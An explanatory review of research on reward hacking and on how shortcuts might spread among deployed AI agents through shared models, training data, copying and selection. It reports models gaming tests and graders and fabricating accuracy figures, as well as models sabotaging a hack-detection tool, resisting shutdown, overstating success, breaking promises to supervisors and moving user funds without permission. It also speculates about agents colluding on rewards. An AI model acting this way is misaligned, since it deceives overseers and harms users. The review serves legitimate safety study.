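# Reward hacking at societal scale: could shortcuts spread through populations of deployed AI agents?

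## Reward hacking in one system, and what it would mean for it to spread

Reward hacking is when an AI system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works, without achieving what the score's designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. The score is usually a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure and reward in place of the outcome they want, which is harder to measure. For example, developers count passed tests when they want working software, and collect user ratings when they want helpful conversation. The evaluator is whatever decides whether the work passes, such as a test suite, a scoring program, another AI model acting as a judge, a customer or a regulator.

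For most of its history, reward hacking was a problem involving one system and one score. Companies now run very large numbers of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out real tasks. Many of these agents share an underlying model, and some read or grade each other's work, so a hack that one agent finds might turn up in thousands of others. How likely that is depends on how reward hacking works in a single system.

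### A program that satisfies a faulty test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, describe a case in which a language model receives a programming problem with four public tests, two of which expect the wrong answer, and sixteen hidden tests, all correct. The model's first program is right, so it passes every correct test and fails the two faulty ones. The model then sees one of those failures, with no hint that the test is wrong, and rewrites its program. The new version passes the faulty test but fails most of the hidden ones. The public tests are the proxy metric, and a working program is the intended outcome. The rewrite is a shortcut, here meaning a particular hack that could recur or that another agent could adopt.

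Reward hacking doesn't require an intent to cheat. When Chen and colleagues sorted such failures by type, crude hard-coding (an if-statement that returns the expected wrong answer) was fairly rare. In most models the most common type, at 40–70% of errors, was a drift in meaning, where the model treated its first reading of the problem as mistaken and then solved a different problem. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines cheating in its 2025 guidance on AI evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of how the model interpreted the task. A shortcut can therefore spread through a population of agents even if none of them identifies it as a shortcut.

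Reward hacking is one kind of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal statement of an objective while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for specification gaming with a customer-service agent instructed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. An agent that optimizes for high ratings will leave the link out more often when the customer is angry. The average rating then overstates the quality of the service, even though every rating is genuine and the agent hasn't tampered with the scoring code.

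Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975 and applies well beyond computers. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how the problem develops in AI models. Early in training, high proxy scores go together with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data, and for these outputs the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

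Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, that is, if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

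Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but less true reward. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no policy earns more proxy reward than another while earning less true reward.

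Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The definition is deliberately strict, though, because a proxy counts as hackable if a bad change of policy exists, even if a real system never comes across it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect loopholes nearly everywhere, but how often models use them has to be measured.

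### How often single systems do it

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran thirteen models through multi-step data and programming tasks in a sealed computing environment. Each task has an honest solution and a natural shortcut. In one task, the model must search a 50-megabyte service log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done properly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a folder of the grader's metadata and copied them out in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never loaded the required statistical model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

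Each job also comes in a harder variant, with the same loopholes but more honest work to do. Exploit rates for five of the thirteen models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because the two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly by having it imitate examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The gap between their rates is far too wide to be chance (the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero), and it appears in all four families of task. Thaman still calls the comparison observational, since everything about the later training differs, not only the reinforcement learning. On the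 harder variants, the rate rose in all thirteen models. The rises from zero are too small to count individually, but the pattern across models is solid evidence that models take more shortcuts when the honest route is harder.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied four such before-and-after pairs in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Reinforcement training raised the rate of specification gaming in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. A model that gamed 10% of its tasks before training would therefore game between 13% and 27% afterwards. The coding settings showed by far the largest increase. Part of the effect may be due to greater competence, since some of the weaker models could not get far enough into the complicated tasks to hack them.

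Both results point in the same direction, but they differ enormously in size. Thaman found a 23-fold difference between the two DeepSeek models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a rate 56% higher in R1 than in V3. R1 is a sibling of R1-Zero, but its training also included imitating examples. The tasks differed too, so neither number can be taken as the effect of reinforcement learning in general. It seems fairly safe to say that reinforcement learning usually increases reward hacking.

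There is no single trend in whether newer models hack more or less. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, calls the evidence mixed. The company behind the coding tool Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Tests on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while tests on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed less hacking in more capable models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on models that were asked to break into simulated computer systems within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear relation to capability. The Decoder's *Every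 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. AISI's rates are lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases.

The evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard set-up. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

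Differences between tasks can affect hacking rates more than differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Rogero notes that its successor, Opus 4.6, attempted to hack in about 80% of its tries at an early version of a benchmark named MirrorCode. The model's character seems unlikely to have changed that much between versions. The rate depends on the model, its training, its instructions and the task, so a figure from one benchmark is a poor guide to what the same model will do in a workplace. The hacks have clearly become more sophisticated. Rogero describes a progression from early systems that stumbled on simple exploits to agents that work through several steps to recover an answer key.

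Reward hacking also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an August 2026 analysis by the research group Transluce, which found agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work in real coding sessions. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts severe.

### How an agent optimises after its training has ended

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed, but it can still start optimising for the proxy, because it receives feedback while it works (error messages, test results, ratings) and tries again. This is called in-context reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues described two routes to it in 2024.

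In output refinement, the agent keeps revising its work in response to the score. For example, an agent that writes social media posts to win engagement might reread its earlier posts and make the next ones more provocative, so that engagement and toxicity rise together. Wang and colleagues describe the same escalation in their survey. In policy refinement, the agent instead changes how it works. For example, an agent trying to pay a bill might get an error message about insufficient funds and respond by moving money from another of the user's accounts without permission.

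The faulty-test experiment measured a case of output refinement. Chen and colleagues took 184 programming tasks, swapped the expected answers of two public tests in each, and let six models revise their programs over several turns. All six got worse, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's decline is more striking because it improved from turn to turn on the same kind of task when the tests were sound. GPT-5 changed its program to fit a bad test, then often undid the change when the next piece of feedback was correct. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by McKee-Reid and colleagues, provides an example of policy refinement. Four OpenAI models with ordinary safety training and no special training in gameable tasks began to game specifications just by reflecting on their previous attempts and trying again.

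Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score can select a hack, even if the agent never reflects on anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this selection as a form of optimisation in its own right. If a hack appears in a fraction $p$ of answers, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 100, that is 63%. If the hack also scores highest, selection will return it most of the time, although the model produces it in only 1% of answers.

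An agent's instructions can also contain a reward hack. Many companies let software revise an agent's standing prompt (the text it reads before each task) and keep the revisions that score well. In one production system, a revision raised the pass rate that a judge model gave to the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent had started using words that the judge scored highly, but its precision in finding actual defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the whole gain as "lexical camouflage".

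Wahi notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect an entire class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation in a single conversation may spoil one. This is the most important consequence for populations, because many agents read the same prompt. A shared prompt is also easy to inspect and roll back, unlike model weights.

### Four ways for a shortcut to become common

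Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, CNA reported in October 2026. The figure shows the scale of one company's product, but it doesn't measure how many of those accounts have active agents or whether any agents hack their rewards.

In a population of that size the same shortcut can become common in at least four ways, and they are easy to confuse.

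Agents may find the same shortcut independently, because they are alike or because they face the same flaw. Rogero gives an example from BrowseComp, a web-research test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented eighteen such attempts in separate runs, two of them successful. The model did not have to learn the idea from another run. To show that agents rediscovered a shortcut independently, a researcher needs agents that had no contact, and ideally a comparison between copies of one model and a mixture of different models.

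Copying means that an agent adopts a shortcut because it saw another agent's code, plan, message or result. Proving it requires an experiment that compares otherwise identical agents with and without access to an earlier hack, because agents that leave the same hack in a shared folder may each have found the same flaw independently. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026.

A shortcut can also pass from one model to the next through training. In a harmless example from Rogero, OpenAI built a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used its outputs to fine-tune newer models, and several versions kept mentioning goblins. The evidence for the cause is in the training data and in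 comparisons between generations of models, and watching deployed agents talk to each other would not have revealed it.

Finally, reward hacking could spread through selection, in which the mix of agents changes even though no agent changes its behaviour. NIST points out that loopholes in a test penalise models that stick to the intent of the instructions. The distortion can be large. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the uncorrected time horizon is more than twenty times as long as the one METR's standard method gives. If customers use such scores to choose agents, agents that hack gain users. To show that this is happening, a researcher would need data on adoption over time and evidence that customers chose agents because of their scores, not their price or real quality.

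The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the links between agents does not stop them from finding the same shortcut independently. Repairing the flawed test works against both rediscovery and copying, but a model whose weights already encode the habit can still look for other flaws.

### What would count as compounding

Harm from a shortcut compounds when the harm *per agent* rises as the number of agents grows. A shortcut can be very common without compounding. If agents hack 0.6% of their tasks, a million tasks contain about 6,000 hacked results and ten million contain about 60,000. That may be a serious amount of bad work, but each additional agent adds as much harm as the one before.

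A toy calculation shows how contact between agents could spread a shortcut. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular shortcut. Without contact, $n$ agents produce $n/1000$ hackers on average. If the agents share a record of their work and all adopt the shortcut as soon as one finds it, the average becomes $n$ times the chance that at least one agent finds it, or $n\,(1-0.999^n)$.

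| Agents | Hackers without contact | Hackers if all copy the first find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 10,000 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the first column of results by ten and the second by almost a hundred. In the second column, the number of hackers grows roughly with the square of the population while discoveries are rare, and the growth slows once nearly every agent has the shortcut. Perfect copying is an extreme assumption. Real agents may ignore what they read or report it, and someone may fix the flaw in the meantime.

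Counting the agents that hack can also miss part of the harm. Suppose a company has three agents review each payment, and each misses one fraud in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fraud one time in a million, but if they share a blind spot, that can rise to one in a hundred. At that rate the second and third reviewers add nothing, even though each agent's own error rate is unchanged and no agent has copied anything. Cooperation could also cause harm that a count misses, if agents together carry out hacks that none could manage alone. The main case so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

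Measures of reward hacking can rise for reasons other than compounding. Total incidents go up whenever companies deploy more agents. The rate per task goes up when the tasks get harder, as Thaman's variants show, and the recorded rate goes up when monitors improve. A convincing test for compounding would hold the model, tasks and evaluator fixed, vary only the number of agents and the contact between them, and measure whether harm per agent rises.

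## How shared models and training data give many agents the same shortcut

Agents can take the same shortcut without communicating with each other. The simplest cause is a shared model. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. They differ only in their prompts and in the randomness in how the model picks each word.

Agents that run different models can also fail in the same way, because developers train those models on overlapping data that may contain the shortcut. Rogero cites work by Zech and colleagues on models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models relied partly on which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Any other model trained on those scans could have picked up the same false clue.

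A broken task can have the same effect on models that have little else in common. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with faulty tests, all six models, from more than one company, wrote worse programs as they revised.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of taking a particular shortcut on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about 10 of them take it each day, and more than 20 do so on fewer than two days in a thousand. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 agents take the shortcut in response to the same trigger, such as an ambiguous line in a shared prompt, and that the trigger comes up on 1% of days. The average is still 10 agents a day, but all 1,000 take the shortcut on the days when the trigger comes up and none take it on the rest.

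Most real populations will fall somewhere in between. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With $n$ agents that each fail with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the number of failures (roughly, how far a typical day is from the average) is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

For the company's 1,000 agents, this gives:

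| Correlation between agents | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures would be very hard to detect in a trial with a few agents, yet it more than triples the standard deviation of the number of failures. The effect grows with the population. A million independent agents would produce an average of 10,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 100. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 31,500.

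Correlation alone leaves the expected number of failures per agent at 0.01 however many agents there are, so it is not compounding. It can lead to compounding when the harm depends on how many agents fail at once. If the company's staff can find and undo 50 bad results a day, independent failures would almost never exceed that limit. The shared trigger would leave 950 bad results uncorrected on one day in a hundred. If the company had only 50 agents, the same staff could correct every bad result.

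A thousand identical faults are easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and one repair may fix them all. Both advantages depend on whoever checks the work being able to see the fault.

### How similar the errors of language models are

The clearest figures on shared errors among copies of one model come from forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper, agents answered 50 questions in separate runs, with no contact. The errors of two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. The correlation was higher for Mistral's model (0.833) and lower for Llama (0.588).

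A standard formula, $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$, converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.679, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand to about 1.5. When ten honest agents traded in a market, they were right 67.6% of the time (plus or minus 5.2 points), compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The difference is too small to show that the market reduced accuracy, but ten independent forecasters should have done noticeably better than one.

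Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of such cases, although neither company had announced any link between the models.

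Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes a pair of models similar. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. In their regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often when both are wrong. This weakens the protection a customer gets from using several suppliers, since customers usually want the most accurate models.

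Shared errors also weaken checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. A judge model could similarly miss a shortcut that it would also have taken.

Researchers call this loss of variety algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Companies choosing AI agents may be in the same position if each picks the top-ranked model.

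It is hard to say how much agreement is too much. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. But 20 excellent human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants, so comparing the models with random ranking is rather harsh.

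*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any estimate of monoculture depends on what the analyst thinks independent models would do, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. With some choices, the estimated monoculture almost disappears. For example, unrelated models often miss the same questions because those questions are hard, so a baseline that accounts for difficulty leaves less agreement to explain.

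The objection is good, but it concerns the cause of joint failures more than their size. If 900 out of 1,000 agents exploit a broken test, the company has 900 bad results, whether because the agents share a model or because the flaw is obvious to any model. But the cause does determine whether adding a second model would help.

None of these studies measured reward hacking. Choosing the wrong option in a quiz is different from tampering with a grader, so agents' hacks could be more or less correlated than their mistakes. The studies make it unsafe to assume that agents hack independently, but they don't show how correlated the hacks would be.

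### How training makes a shortcut common in a model

Copies of a model share whatever habits its training gave it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a hack only after the model has tried it by chance. After that, the hack's growth depends on how often the model tries it and how much better it scores than the alternatives.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to predict this growth. The Beam team measured how often its model showed various behaviours just before reinforcement learning began. These starting rates were informative, but training could change them dramatically. Predictions improved when the team also accounted for each behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much more reward it earned than the alternatives.

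In the simplest equation of this type, a behaviour with share $p_0$ at the start has a share $p_t$ after $t$ rounds of training, where

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+s\,t$$

and $s$ combines the behaviour's advantage with the speed of learning. A hack that begins in 1% of attempts reaches half of all attempts after $4.6/s$ rounds. A hack that begins in 0.01% of attempts takes $9.2/s$ rounds. Making a hack a hundred times rarer before training thus only doubles the time it needs, unless it becomes so rare that it never occurs at all. If the developer changes the reward so that $s$ is negative, the hack declines. The Beam team did change its reward, and its method accurately predicted how far the misbehaviour would fall.

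The starting point also helps explain why related models end up alike. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are common early in training receive more of the reinforcement. Two products trained from the same starting model could therefore develop the same habits even if separate teams did the later training. This result comes from a toy model, though, and real training runs differ in many other ways.

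Blocking a known hack may not remove the pressure to hack. Rogero recounts that when the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero also argues that OpenAI reinforced exploit-seeking when it kept training models that were successfully hacking its internal systems.

### From one hack to a general habit

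Several experiments show that models can generalise a learned shortcut well beyond the task where it earned the reward, so the problem may not stay contained.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, built a dataset of more than a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the grading of small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained four models, including GPT-4.1 and two sizes of Qwen3, to imitate the examples. The trained models then hacked in new settings. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave high rewards. GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid shutdown and gave answers with no obvious connection to grading, such as fantasies about becoming a dictator.

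In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model in conditions closer to those in which companies train their products. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. One hack was to end a program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. As the model learned to hack, it also misbehaved more on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. When researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

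The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training, because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the hacks beforehand. The effect also seems to depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI trained models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new exploits much more readily than Qwen models, which got significantly better at them only when a prompt explicitly asked them to hack. So if two companies train different models on the same flawed tasks, one model may learn a general habit of hacking while the other learns a few narrow tricks.

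### When a model learns to look for the grader

The most general habit of this kind is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking a test result but does the work properly because it thinks a grader would probably catch the fake.

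A reward-seeker and a model that tries to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that each copy's behaviour follows what its documents said the grader rewards.

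The models came from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, without the safety training that released models receive. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed it to finish its task. The late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two stages.

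Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late-stage model followed the grader's preference more than the early-stage model did, while its choices between other authorities (users against OpenAI's leadership, for instance) changed much less. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but mixed on the other two evaluations that the study examined most closely.

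The same test links reward-seeking to reward hacking. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open-weight models to hack. When the grader conflicted with other authorities, the ordinary GPT-OSS-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 points, and the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5 the increase was smaller, from 2 points in the ordinary model to 15 in the version trained to hack.

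It isn't clear how widely the o3 result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

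Varied training may be part of the explanation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

If 100,000 rounds of training take place in a single environment with one loophole, a hack specific to that loophole can earn reward in every round. If the same rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments with different loopholes, each specific hack can earn reward in only 1,000 rounds, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn it in all 100,000. The general habit can therefore start out much rarer than the specific hacks and still overtake them. In an earlier toy model in *Physics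 of RL*, enough variety in training could also make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start.

If the prediction is right, broadening a model's training could backfire. Developers often do this to keep the model from overfitting to one flawed test, but it could replace many narrow tricks with one general habit of taking shortcuts. Copies of such a model deployed in a thousand companies might each take a different shortcut, and an investigator who looked for repeats of one shortcut would miss the common cause. It is not yet known whether this happens in the strongest current models.

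### How one model's habits reach the next

A habit can outlast the model that learned it if developers train later models on the earlier one's outputs. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's harmless goblin habit, for which OpenAI reconstructed most of the chain of events.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

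The habit spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of the creatures rose in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. A search also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which contains the examples a model learns to imitate. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

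OpenAI directly measured the faulty reward and the spread to ordinary conversations, but it inferred the final link, from the fine-tuning data to GPT-5.5's behaviour. It did not report training a comparison model without the creature words. The inference is very plausible. However, strange metaphors are easier to pass on than a working exploit, which is useful only where a later model encounters a similar flaw.

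A habit may even pass through data that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the filtered sequences. This copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Training a model on numbers written by a misaligned one similarly made it give some misaligned answers.

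The effect generally failed to appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. Models that share an origin are therefore more likely to pick up each other's habits when one is trained on another's outputs, as well as more likely to make the same mistakes in the first place. However, the experiments tested broad traits, and a tendency to use one specific exploit might not transfer in the same way.

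Agents that train together might also steer each other's rewards, though this is still speculation. The idea builds on research into opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change what other agents learn. Suppose language-model agents share a training environment, and each agent's score falls when its peers report it for breaking a rule. The peers then have some control over which behaviours training reinforces. They could report agents that refuse to join in a hack and spare those that take part, turning a penalty for breaking rules into another measure to game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that opponent shaping often leads to cooperation. Cooperation is usually welcome, but these agents would be cooperating to raise each other's scores.

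### Whether filtering and retraining break the chain

Developers choose what they train on, so they can interrupt this process by repairing the reward, deleting hacked outputs and training a clean model. The goblin case gives this some support. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI then removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

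OpenAI first looked into the creatures in November, but their numbers did not seem alarming then. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, to reduce the habit. The delay matters because a company that releases models every few months may start training the next one before it understands a fault in the last.

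Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to filter because a developer can search for the word, although OpenAI still had to check for raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A program that passes its tests through a hack contains no such word to search for. If the developer keeps only the outputs that pass, they will keep the successful hacks and may discard honest failures.

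Further training can hide a habit without removing it. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their hacking model standard safety training based on human feedback, it behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved in more complex tasks of the kind agents carry out. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a similar difficulty in models trained on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a proxy metric or a model that grades itself. Some of the shortcuts the models learned spread through further training or became harder to remove.

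MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success when they changed the original training by telling the model that hacking was acceptable in that setting. With this method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. For subliminal learning, the experiments suggest not training a model on the outputs of a suspect model with the same origin, even if those outputs have been filtered.

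## How agents copy shortcuts from one another

Agents might copy a shortcut from one another within minutes, without any change to their weights, through a shared record, which is any file, repository, memory or message board where agents see each other's earlier work. By comparison, a shortcut can take months to pass from an old model to a new one when a developer trains the new model on the old one's outputs.

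Two studies from the autumn of 2026 separated copying from independent discovery by controlling what each agent could see. One showed ordinary commercial models a single cheat. The other trained small models to hack, then put them on teams with much stronger models. Models copied cheats in both studies, nearly every time in some conditions, but the two studies differed considerably on which models did so.

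### A cheat in the team's file

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and analysis in writing before starting it. The total counts each session in which a model submits work as one agent, so an agent that works for three rounds counts three times.

Each agent received a programming problem whose visible tests included one with a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Chen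 and colleagues had used a similar task, but their instructions did not forbid cheating.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were accepted and correct programs were rejected. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

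Those figures overstate the effect of the example alone. Agents in teams already cheated 33% of the time (133 of 408) in the first round, when the file was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Lone agents given that sentence and no example cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence was therefore enough to start the cheating, and being in a team made no visible difference by itself.

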